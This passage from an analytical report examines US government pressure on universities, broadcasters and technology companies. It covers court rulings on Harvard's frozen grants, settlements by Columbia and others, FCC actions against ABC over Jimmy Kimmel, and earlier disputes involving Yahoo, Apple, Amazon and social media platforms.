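### Why Burroughs ruled for Harvard

Harvard sued on 21 April 2025, and Judge Burroughs ruled on 3 September. The government's lawyers argued that the April letter was an offer, and that rejecting one is a legal act rather than speech. They made much the same argument about Anthropic in 2026.

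Burroughs held that this refusal was protected. The government was trying to control who taught at Harvard, what they taught and whom the university admitted, all of which fall under academic freedom, and Harvard had said it was refusing in order to keep that freedom. Her ruling goes further than Judge Lin's in Anthropic's case, which protected what the company said about its limits but not the refusal itself. But the ruling depends heavily on what officials had demanded, so a university that refused to hand over attendance records would have a much weaker claim.

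She also declined to treat Harvard as a government contractor. Contractor status would have given officials more latitude under *Umbehr*, but she said Harvard would have won under that test too.

In assessing the government's motive, Burroughs noted that only one of the ten conditions in the 11 April letter concerned antisemitism, which the demands were supposed to address, while six concerned matters such as hiring, admissions and teaching. She found nothing in the record to show that officials had gathered data on antisemitism at Harvard or weighed the value of any grant in the two weeks between announcing their review and freezing the money. All they had learned in that time was that Harvard would not give in. They had also ignored reforms the university had been making since January 2024.

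Officials' later remarks further weakened the government's case. Trump told reporters in May that whenever Harvard fights, "they lose another $250 million". Burroughs concluded that officials had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" for an ideological attack.

The Title VI claim was easier because nobody disputed that the agencies had skipped the required procedure. The agencies said they had instead used their general power, under a regulation, to end grants that no longer served agency priorities. But they had not mentioned that power when they froze the money, and the priority they eventually cited was fighting discrimination. Burroughs held that agencies cannot use a regulation to avoid a statute written specifically to address discrimination.

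Burroughs also criticised Harvard for tolerating hateful behaviour for too long. Her order lets officials cut funds over discrimination if they follow Title VI, but permanently bars them from cutting funds without following it or in retaliation for protected speech. The National Institutes of Health restored the first $46 million that month. Burroughs entered final judgment on 20 October, according to Abufarha and Waugh (2025), and payments have since resumed.

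### New demands after the ruling

The government appealed in December 2025, Law360 reported, while settlement talks continued. Trump had been asking Harvard for $500 million. Its administrators would not pay cash and were instead discussing a job-training scheme worth up to that amount. On 2 February 2026, after the *New York Times* reported that the White House had dropped its demand for a payment, Trump raised his demand to $1 billion and said the matter should be criminal, according to *Trump ups demands from Harvard, seeks $1 billion settlement* (Harvey and Klein, 2026).

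Eleven days later the Justice Department sued Harvard for admissions data. It sued again on 20 March, this time under Title VI, seeking the return of past grants, an end to current ones and an outside monitor. An administration official complained to CNN that Harvard's negotiators had been close to a deal and then "ghosted" (Klein, 2026, *Trump administration sues Harvard, alleging school didn't protect Jewish students*). Agencies often sue when talks fail, so the remark is weak evidence of motive.

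The March lawsuit also followed Title VI's requirements much more closely than the freeze had. The health department had opened an investigation in February 2025, notified Harvard of a violation on 30 June and met its representatives in July. If officials had taken these steps before freezing the grants, Harvard would have found it harder to call the cuts retaliation.

Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the suit on 13 August in a four-page order (Stearns, *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Most of the incidents dated from the 2023–24 school year, three from March 2025, and none from after the June notice. The government argued that it could never win a Title VI case if a university could escape by reforming once officials threatened its funding. Stearns replied that Congress wanted reform, and that Title VI does not exist to penalise a university for past lapses.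 He added that Harvard's failure to follow the government's exact commands did not show that it was unwilling to obey the law.

His reading leaves a gap, since a university could neglect harassed students for a year and owe the government nothing if it improved after receiving notice. But those students can sue for themselves. In 2024 Stearns allowed Jewish students to pursue a Title VI claim against Harvard, and Harvard later settled. The government has appealed his dismissal of its case. According to Higher Ed Dive's *DOJ's antisemitism lawsuit against Harvard dismissed*, he did not address Harvard's argument that the suit was retaliatory.

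Another judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the admissions-data suit because the Justice Department had not taken all the required steps before suing. He did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or whether it might eventually have to hand over the data, according to The New Republic's *Harvard Wins Against Trump's Extreme Lawsuit Over Admissions Data*.

The administration opened an investigation in July into whether Harvard's financial aid discriminates against American students, and another in October into fraud in a visa programme for visiting students and scholars. Harvard's legal fees rose from $20 million in 2022 to about $210 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Legal Bill Hits $210 Million as Fights With Trump Administration Continue* (2026). That total covers all its legal work, not only its disputes with the administration.

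### The appeal

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the funding case on 5 October 2026. The Justice Department's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. He argued that Harvard was seeking payment under contracts and should have gone to the Court of Federal Claims, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). He said the grant terms would let officials stop the money even over Harvard's use of lead paint.

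Judge Sandra Lynch told him that there had been "no investigation" and no findings. The first claim is a little too strong, since the health department had opened an investigation two months before the freeze, but it had made no findings by then. According to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, Judge Gustavo Gelpí pointed out that the previous administration had settled two Title VI cases with Harvard, which took steps to improve as part of those settlements. Judge Joshua Dunlap, a Trump appointee, was more receptive to the government and asked whether Burroughs had in effect ordered a payment.

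The judges did not rule immediately. If they accept the jurisdictional argument, Harvard could lose the restored grants without any appeals court deciding that the cuts were lawful.

In a separate case, a First Circuit panel refused on 3 December to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the administration from ending awarded grants solely because of the president's current priorities (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*). The judgment threatens officials' power to end grants on that basis, which they had used instead of Title VI.

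### Columbia and the other settlements

Columbia lost federal funding before it had refused any demands. On 7 March 2025, four days after announcing a review, officials cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts. They then demanded changes to student discipline and admissions, and outside control of the department that teaches Middle Eastern studies. Columbia agreed to most of this on 21 March. The government did not restore the money, and in April the National Institutes of Health froze more of Columbia's funding.

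The two sides settled on 23 July. Columbia agreed to pay the Treasury $200 million over three years and another $21 million to resolve claims about its treatment of Jewish employees. It promised to review its Middle East programmes, give the government admissions data broken down by race, and reduce its financial dependence on foreign students. An outside monitor, Bart Schwartz, reports on its compliance every six months. Columbia admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement does not let the government dictate its hiring, admissions decisions or academic speech. In return, most of the cancelled grants resumed.

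Columbia's case somewhat weakens the charge that the government retaliated against Harvard. Officials cut Columbia's funding without waiting for it to refuse their demands, which suggests that they might have cut Harvard's even if it hadn't refused. But the case doesn't help the government under Title VI, because officials skipped the required procedure at Columbia too. Some of the terms Columbia agreed to, such as relying less on foreign students' fees, also had little to do with protecting Jewish students.

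| University | Money at stake | Outcome | Price | Did the money return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $2.2 billion in grants frozen | Won in court, September 2025; appeal pending | No settlement | Yes, by court order |
| Columbia | About $400 million cancelled | Settled, July 2025 | $221 million | Mostly |
| Brown | $510 million under threat | Settled, July 2025 | $50 million over ten years to job-training groups | Yes |
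| Cornell | More than $250 million cut | Settled, November 2025 | $30 million to the government and $30 million for farm research | Yes |
| Northwestern | $790 million frozen | Settled, November 2025 | $75 million | Yes |
| UCLA | $584 million suspended | Faculty and researchers won injunctions, August to November 2025 | No settlement | Mostly, by court order |

### The University of California

The Justice Department announced on 29 July 2025 that UCLA had violated Title VI, and agencies suspended $584 million in research grants within days. This time the government had made a finding first, but it had not held a hearing or reported to Congress. In August officials asked UCLA for $1 billion, plus $172 million for people with discrimination claims. They also wanted UCLA's hospitals to stop gender-transition treatment for minors, which is unrelated to the antisemitism finding.

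The university negotiated rather than sue, and its staff filed the lawsuits. Judge Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic, was already hearing a case brought by University of California researchers. Her orders in August and September restored most of UCLA's grants.

In November she issued a broader preliminary injunction in a case brought by faculty groups and unions. She found that officials had a "playbook" of opening civil rights investigations to justify cutting off money and force universities to change their ideology. Professors had testified that they were avoiding certain subjects in their teaching and research. Her order barred the administration from cutting the university's funds or demanding payments from it over alleged discrimination without following Title VI. As at Harvard, the government then tried another approach, suing the university in February 2026 under a different part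 of the Civil Rights Act over the treatment of Jewish employees at UCLA.

### The compact

On 1 October 2025 the administration invited nine universities to sign a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education" and promised signatories preference for federal money. Signatories would have to freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15% of undergraduates, and abolish or transform departments that "belittle" conservative ideas. Under the compact, universities could choose other values if they gave up "federal benefits".

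The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused first, on 10 October. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that science funding should depend on scientific merit alone. Brown, Dartmouth and the universities of Pennsylvania, Southern California, Virginia and Arizona refused within two weeks. Vanderbilt offered comments, and the University of Texas at Austin did not publicly commit. None of the nine had signed by the administration's deadline in November. Virginia made a separate agreement with the Justice Department five days after refusing. It paid no money but promised to follow the department's guidance on discrimination.

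Brown and the University of Pennsylvania had settled with the administration in July, which gave them about three months before the next set of demands. They refused those demands without immediately losing the money they had recovered.

The compact involved no accusation, and a university could read the terms before deciding. In those respects it was fairer than freezing grants first and negotiating afterwards. But Congress had not written these conditions, and the one about conservative ideas would have applied well beyond any funded research. A university could have challenged that condition on much the same grounds that HIV groups used to challenge Congress's requirement that they oppose prostitution.

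### Telling enforcement from a pretext

Officials can cut a university's funds in retaliation even when the university has broken the law. Harvard's failures were real, and Judge Burroughs still found that the government had retaliated. The order of events is better evidence of motive. An agency enforcing Title VI has reason to investigate, and to ask what the university has already fixed, before it decides on a penalty. In Harvard's case, federal officials froze the money first and found a violation eleven weeks later.

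Their demands are also evidence. A university that ignores assaults on Jewish students needs better discipline and a complaints office that works. Auditing the politics of its physics department or stopping tuberculosis research would do nothing for those students. The earlier settlements Gelpí mentioned are a useful comparison because they show how the government dealt with complaints against the same university when it was not also trying to change the university's politics.

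The government's best answer is that the ordinary procedure had failed. Jewish students had put up with harassment for more than a year, those earlier settlements had not solved the problem, and universities move quickly only when a lot of money is at risk. This argument has some merit, since Harvard tightened its disciplinary system after the freeze, although it had begun its reforms more than a year earlier. The need for speed could justify starting the Title VI process at once and setting short deadlines, but it does not explain why officials wanted to audit professors' opinions or why Harvard's offer to discuss antisemitism made no difference.

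So far the courts have mostly agreed with the universities, but not all on the same point. Burroughs made a final finding of retaliation, while Lin's finding in the University of California case was preliminary. Stearns and Joun dismissed the government's lawsuits without deciding why it had brought them. Manganis (2026) reports in *Harvard Can Probe EEOC's Motives For Bias Investigation* that another federal judge in Massachusetts said on 4 December 2026 she would let Harvard look into the administration's motive for demanding years of employment data. Harvard may therefore get evidence of what officials told each other in private, which is harder to obtain than their posts.

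## News and broadcasting companies: pressure through licences, mergers and access

Officials can put pressure on a broadcaster without making any formal decision, because its owners need the FCC to renew licences and approve mergers. ABC, for example, owns eight licensed stations and relies on other companies' stations to carry its programmes in most of the country. Without a formal decision, a broadcaster may have nothing to challenge in court, whereas Harvard could challenge the freeze on its grants because officials had put it in writing.

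### The commission's case for policing the news

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, bases his argument on the duties that stations accept in return for free use of the airwaves. The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) lists these duties, which include giving rival candidates equal opportunities for airtime and not broadcasting hoaxes or distorting the news. His argument is strongest when a station knowingly invents a report, because the station is then using a public resource to deceive the public, and nobody else may use its frequency to correct the lie.

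The policy against news distortion, which dates from 1969, covers only deliberate falsification of a report about a significant event, not honest mistakes or slanted opinions. The commission looks for evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a manager's instructions to staff.

Two days after Carr became chairman in January 2025, the FCC revived complaints that its staff had dismissed in the last days of the Biden administration against ABC, CBS and NBC stations. It did not revive a petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia. The FCC said that petition concerned false claims on a cable channel, which it does not license, and that nobody had shown the station had aired them. The distinction is reasonable, but the ABC complaint accused the network of favouring Kamala Harris when it hosted a presidential debate, which looks more like an objection to its editorial judgment than an allegation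 that it faked news. The ABC complaint was still pending in August 2026.

Carr's use of the equal-opportunities rule is harder to defend. According to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the commission has been investigating the daytime talk show *The View* under that rule, although its staff exempted the programme in 2002. Carr has said he sees no need to enforce the same rule on talk radio, where many of the best-known hosts are conservative.

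Protect Democracy (2026), a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, urged the commission to repeal the news distortion policy, arguing that it is inherently open to abuse. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, called the public interest standard "hopelessly vague" and argued that the commission cannot take away a licence over practices its rules do not clearly forbid. Repeal would leave the commission less able to act against a station that faked the news, but viewers would lose little if such cases are as rare as the policy's strict terms suggest.

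### Two settlements and a merger

ABC settled a lawsuit with Donald Trump in December 2024, before he returned to office. Its anchor George Stephanopoulos had said on air that a jury found Trump liable for rape, when the jury had found him liable for sexual abuse. ABC agreed to give $15 million to a future Trump museum and $1 million for his legal fees. The network had legal reasons to settle, since a judge had refused to dismiss the suit and had just ordered Trump and Stephanopoulos to testify under oath. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of official pressure, although ABC knew that Trump would soon control the government.

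Paramount, which owned CBS, had a much stronger defence. Trump sued CBS in October 2024 under a Texas consumer protection law, accusing *60 Minutes* of deceptively editing an interview with Harris. Paramount called the suit an affront to the First Amendment. But it needed the FCC to approve its sale to the film company Skydance, and one of the complaints Carr had revived concerned the same interview. In early July 2025 Paramount agreed to settle for $16 million, mostly towards Trump's future presidential library, without apologising.

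The commission approved the sale on 24 July, about three weeks later. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes. Verizon, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T also gave up diversity efforts to get their deals approved, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026).

Paramount and Carr both said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the merger. The timing makes Paramount's denial hard to believe, as the company had little legal reason to pay so much. The timing is weaker evidence against Carr's denial, because the commission may have been ready to approve the merger anyway. A company that doesn't know whether settling will help its merger has reason to pay even if nobody asks it to.

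Settling also did not end ABC's conflict with Trump. After a later dispute with the network, Trump said, "Last time I went after them, they gave me $16 million," according to FIRE. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, said in a statement the agency published that "no amount of capitulation" would protect media companies.

### How Jimmy Kimmel went off the air

The September 2025 suspension of ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel is the clearest example of government pressure without an order. On 15 September, five days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Kimmel accused Trump's supporters of trying to disown the suspect and score political points from the killing.

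Two days later, Carr responded on a podcast that the monologue was part of a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. He then warned, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could act on Kimmel, or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". He also suggested that local stations tell ABC they would no longer carry the show, because the stations could face fines or lose their licences over news distortion.

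Within hours, Nexstar said its ABC stations would stop showing Kimmel. Nexstar needed the commission's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. ABC suspended the programme that evening, and Sinclair, another large owner of ABC stations, also dropped it. Carr publicly thanked Nexstar. According to ABC, he answered a reporter's question about the suspension with an animated clip of two television characters celebrating.

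Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made his threat over Jimmy Kimmel's monologue in an interview, and private companies then took the show off the air. The commission itself had not voted, opened a case or sent a letter about the monologue. Courts can review a fine or the loss of a licence, but ABC had suffered neither. Nexstar had little reason to sue the agency whose approval it wanted for a merger. Kimmel could have sued Carr for coercing his employer, as the National Rifle Association sued a New York regulator, but he would have had to prove that ABC acted because of the threat.

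ABC's own statements would have made that difficult. When the network announced Kimmel's return on 22 September, its parent company, Disney, said it had suspended the show "to avoid further inflaming a tense situation" and called some of his remarks "ill-timed and thus insensitive". The FCC quoted these words in court a year later to show that Disney had made the decision itself. Even when ABC sued the commission, it called the suspension an exercise of its "editorial judgment". A company that wants to keep its viewers' respect has reason to deny that it gave in to bullying, but the denial helps the officials who may have pressured it.

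### Did the companies act for commercial reasons?

The companies also had commercial reasons to take Kimmel's show off the air. Many viewers found his remarks offensive so soon after a killing. Once Nexstar refused to carry the show, ABC stood to lose a large part of its audience, whatever Carr did next. Nexstar said it had decided alone and had not spoken to the commission beforehand.

That denial proves little, because Carr had made his threat in public and Nexstar did not need a private call to hear it. A company that drops a programme because an official has threatened its merger approval is acting for commercial reasons and also yielding to pressure. Whether the threat had an effect depends on what the companies would have done if Carr had said nothing. Nexstar and ABC left Kimmel on the air for two days after the monologue, then took him off within hours of the podcast.

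Kimmel's quick return partly supports the commercial explanation. Carr had not withdrawn his threat, but Disney faced cancelled subscriptions and protests from hundreds of entertainers. By then, Disney may have judged that keeping Kimmel off the air would hurt it more than angering the commission. This suggests that the threat was one of several pressures on Disney, though it could still have been the deciding one on 17 September.

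The end of Stephen Colbert's show on CBS is a much weaker example. CBS announced the cancellation three days after Colbert called Paramount's settlement a bribe, and a week before the FCC approved the merger. But the network said its reasons were purely financial, and news reports put the show's losses at about $40 million a year. CBS also kept Colbert on the air for another ten months, which makes it less likely that the aim was to silence him.

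In a speech in March 2026, Carr said "President Trump is winning" and listed Colbert's departure among the results, along with the loss of federal money for NPR and PBS, the departures of several news presenters and the new ownership of CBS. ABC treated the speech as a boast about what the FCC had extracted. The FCC replied that Carr was describing changes with many causes and had not credited the agency with any of them. His words support the FCC on that narrow point, but when a regulator celebrates the departure of the president's critics, those who remain have reason to worry.

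The public record shows who spoke, who acted, in what order and what approvals they needed, but not what executives at Disney and Nexstar said to each other before they acted, or whether Carr would have carried out his threat. The companies' emails could settle much of this, but only a lawsuit or a congressional subpoena is likely to produce them. In August 2026 the ACLU requested the commission's records on a later decision about ABC (Katz, 2026, *ACLU Seeks FCC Records Behind Early ABC License Renewals*), but that kind of request does not cover a company's files.

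### The early review of ABC's licences

On 23 April 2026, Kimmel joked that the First Lady had "a glow like an expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner, and on 27 April Trump demanded that ABC fire him. The next day, the commission ordered all eight ABC stations to apply within 30 days to renew licences that were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. ABC could challenge that order.

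The FCC said the order had nothing to do with Kimmel. It had been investigating Disney since March 2025 over reports that the company favoured some groups in hiring, pay and promotion. ABC says it answered more than 600 requests and handed over more than 13,000 pages. The FCC called its answers evasive and said the last of them, on 21 April, raised serious concerns. A long-standing rule allows an early review if it is "essential" to an investigation. The review could lead to a public hearing with wider access to evidence.

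This explanation deserves serious consideration, because employment discrimination is unlawful whatever a network broadcasts. The investigation began six months before Carr's threats over Kimmel. Carr had also discussed early reviews in March 2026, before the joke about the First Lady. The commission called in another company's licences the day before it called in ABC's.

But Trump was complaining about ABC before the investigation began, and had wanted the government to take away its licences since at least 2024. In March 2026 Carr had warned stations airing "fake news" to "correct course before their license renewals come up", so his earlier interest in renewals does not show that he was thinking only about discrimination. In May, more than two weeks after the order, the commission's staff wrote their eleven-page account of what was wrong with Disney's answers.

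Disney sued on 18 August. Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction on 25 November, finding that ABC would probably prove retaliation. She counted at least eleven times Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken this rhetoric "as his marching orders", according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026) reported that she also thought it significant that the commission had chosen its harshest tool, which it had hardly used in half a century, although its lawyers admitted there were other ways to order a hearing.

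The FCC's lawyers had argued that a company with $94 billion in annual revenue was unlikely to be frightened, especially since its stations could keep broadcasting during the review. AliKhan replied that any broadcaster, however rich, would think twice when its licences were at risk. ABC said no political candidate had appeared on *The View* since the FCC began asking about an interview in February. It also put one candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026). ABC's claim that fear of reprisal had led it to stream a speech by Trump instead of broadcasting it was less convincing, because the FCC found that ABC had done the same with a speech by President Biden in 2022.

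The government also argued that AliKhan had no power to hear the case. Congress requires challenges to FCC orders to be brought in the appeals courts, and only after the commission has made a final decision. Under the government's argument, ABC would have had to complete the review before any judge considered why the commission had started it. AliKhan rejected the argument and refused to dismiss the suit.

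The same rules can also protect a broadcaster the president likes. A party that objects to a decision by the commission's staff must ordinarily ask the full commission to review it before going to court, and the commission can delay a court challenge by not acting on the request. In October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington told the commission to respond to an advocacy group seeking review of the staff's decision in the Fox case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

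AliKhan's injunction stops the early review but not threats like the one Carr made on the podcast. ABC had asked her to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce it. She declined because the network had not specified what future threats it might face, Kunzelman and Bedayn reported in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. Carr said he would appeal and that the commission was "moving on dozens of different fronts against broadcasters", according to TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

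### Reporters' access and public money

Officials have been more explicit in disputes over access and funding, which gives judges a decision to review. In February 2025 the White House began excluding the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets, from the Oval Office and Air Force One. It said this was because the agency still used the name "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed it the "Gulf of America".

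Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, ruled for the AP that April. He held that the White House could close an event to all reporters, but could not exclude only some of them for their viewpoint. In June an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend most of his order. The two judges in the majority, Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas, who later formed the majority against Anthropic, thought the president could choose whom to admit to such restricted spaces. The full court left their decision in place in July, and another panel heard the appeal that November. Nobody disputed the motive, so the question was whether a president may use viewpoint to choose who enters a small room. A president must choose somehow when space is short, but the AP asked only for the same chance of a place as its competitors.

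In October 2025 the Pentagon required reporters to acknowledge that it could treat them as security risks, and take away their passes, for seeking information it had not authorised for release. The rules could cover ordinary questions about unclassified matters as well as the secrets the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in protecting. Nearly all the major outlets, including Fox News, refused and handed in their passes. The *New York Times* sued in December, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman held that the main restrictions were unconstitutional. The Pentagon soon replaced the rules with new restrictions, including a requirement that reporters have an escort, and the two sides went back to court.

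NPR and PBS, the national public radio and television networks, won a similar ruling too late to restore most of their federal support. On 1 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to stations, to stop funding the two networks because he considered their news biased. Judge Randolph Moss ruled in March 2026 that the order violated the First Amendment. By then Congress had withdrawn $1.1 billion from the corporation, and the corporation had voted to dissolve itself. The networks could challenge the president's order because it stated his objection to their journalism. Congress's decision would be much harder to overturn, because Congress has no duty to fund public broadcasting and courts rarely strike down a law over individual legislators' motives.

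## Technology companies: how new is the pressure?

Defenders of the administration's treatment of universities and broadcasters often say that both parties have always pressured companies. Technology companies are a good test of that claim because every president since George W. Bush has clashed with at least one.

### Yahoo and the secret court

In 2007 the Bush administration demanded that Yahoo hand over users' communications under the new Protect America Act, which let intelligence agencies collect the messages of people they believed to be abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing that this violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, and won. When Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, according to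 The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reported that the fine would have doubled every week, so four weeks of refusal would have cost more than $26 million. Yahoo began to comply, and later lost its appeal.

The threat was severe, but the government had gone to a judge first, and it asked the court to impose the fine. Two courts considered Yahoo's argument, but the public learned about the case only in stages. The appeals court published a redacted ruling in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo, the press identified the company in 2013, and many of the court papers came out only in 2014. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government had meanwhile shown some of the papers to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data too.

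### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but could not get past its passcode. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guesses. Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders, in this case a search warrant.

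Apple refused, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued publicly that a tool made for one phone could open many others. The company's lawyers added that forcing engineers to write code they objected to would be compelled speech. Apple's refusal is the closest earlier parallel to Anthropic's, since Apple was also declining to remove a safeguard from its own product. The government had a strong case because it had a warrant, the attacker's employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and nobody doubted how serious the crime was.

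The Justice Department accused Apple of protecting its brand, and Donald Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott. But the Obama administration did not cancel Apple's contracts or tell other companies to avoid it. On 21 March prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they said the FBI had succeeded and no longer needed Apple, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). Apple kept its safeguard, and no judge ruled on its objections.

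The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had begun that inquiry because Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, suspected that the head of one technical unit preferred a court victory over Apple to a technical solution. It found no evidence that the FBI could already open the phone when the FBI director told Congress it could not. But the unit had made only halfhearted efforts to break in, according to Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration*. Some officials may therefore have wanted a legal precedent more than the data, but they still had to ask a judge to set one.

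### Amazon and the JEDI contract

In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which many people had expected Amazon to win. Amazon had not refused any government demand, but Trump had for years attacked the company and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned the *Washington Post*. Amazon sued in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the president's hostility had led officials to mark down its bid. It cited a former Pentagon speechwriter's claim that Trump had told his defence secretary in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the contract.

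A judge halted work on JEDI in February 2020, but only because the Pentagon had probably misjudged Microsoft's price. In April, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the officials who chose Microsoft said they had felt no pressure from the White House. He could not be certain there had been none, because government lawyers had told several witnesses not to answer questions about their conversations with the White House. In July 2021, under President Biden, the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying its needs had changed. It later divided the replacement contract among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. No court decided whether Trump had caused Amazon to lose the original contract.

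Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the telephone company Qwest, made an older claim of the same kind. He said the National Security Agency had denied Qwest contracts after the company refused an improper surveillance request in early 2001. He made the claim while fighting insider trading charges and never proved it.

### The Biden administration and social media

In 2021 White House staff pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to suppress posts that discouraged people from getting Covid vaccines. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes several of their messages. One official wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Another complained about a post Facebook had not removed, saying that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust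 law and Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

Facebook gave in to some requests. It removed posts suggesting the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and one of its executives later explained that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". But it refused other requests, and the changes in the law never happened.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued in 2022. Lower courts ordered officials to stop coercing the platforms, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed them 6–3, without deciding whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the order they wanted. They wanted to prevent future pressure, so they had to show that officials would probably cause a platform to restrict their posts again.

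Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, looked first at whether officials had caused the earlier restrictions. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it. Most could not, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before the officials' messages. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but the pressure had largely subsided by the time she sued, and the platforms could keep their policies even if officials said nothing more.

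Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought Hines had proved enough. He argued that Facebook was easier to threaten than a newspaper because it depended on Section 230, feared an antitrust case and needed American diplomats to help it with foreign regulators. He also warned that officials would conclude that coercion "may get by" if it was sophisticated enough. That is a serious weakness in the ruling, because the plaintiffs had obtained more than 20,000 pages of documents, according to *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, and still could not connect the pressure to their own posts.

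After the case returned to the lower court, Trump took office again. On his first day, he signed an order condemning the Biden administration's dealings with the platforms. Two of the plaintiffs took jobs in his health agencies. The two sides settled in March 2026, and Judge Terry Doughty approved the agreement on the 25th.

The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana lasts ten years and bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five platforms over the remaining plaintiffs' own posts. If they make such a threat, the court can only make them retract it. The decree does not bind the Justice Department or the White House, whose staff had sent the harshest messages.

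Louisiana's attorney general said the agreement ended an "assault on free speech". Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, replied that the agreement bans conduct the Supreme Court had found no evidence of and permits what officials had actually done. Techdirt's first claim goes too far, because the Court never decided whether officials had coerced anyone, and it accepted that they had influenced some of the platforms' decisions. On the other side of the dispute, the Brownstone Institute, which opposed pandemic restrictions, also thought the agreement was weak and dismissed the government's concessions as "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

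### Intel's chief executive

On 7 August 2025 Trump posted that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. The concern had some basis. Tan had invested in many Chinese companies. Cadence, a chip design company he used to run, had pleaded guilty the month before to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Intel was also receiving large federal subsidies and making chips for the Pentagon.

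Tan did not resign. He met Trump four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government about a tenth of the company for $8.9 billion, which the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Trump said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

That remark sounds like a description of extortion, but the deal helped Intel, which was short of cash and got its money sooner and with fewer conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders, who seldom agrees with Trump, also supported taxpayers owning part of the companies they subsidise. It is unclear whether Tan could have kept both his job and the shares. Intel made a deal instead of finding out, so its case produced no ruling that other companies could rely on.

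### The apps that tracked immigration agents

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people mark on a map where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 30 June 2025, the day CNN reported on it, senior officials began talking about prosecuting its creator, Joshua Aaron. Attorney General Pam Bondi said he had better "watch out", according to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Apple kept the app in its store for three more months. On 2 October Bondi announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. More than a million people had signed up for it.

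Officials said such apps put agents in danger. Eight days earlier, a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had looked up apps that track agents. That gave Apple its own reason to reconsider. After Aaron sued in December, government lawyers argued that he had failed to separate official criticism from Apple's independent reasons, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Their predecessors had argued much the same in *Murthy*, but Bondi's boast makes the argument harder to believe in Aaron's case. As of mid-November 2026, the judge had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss.

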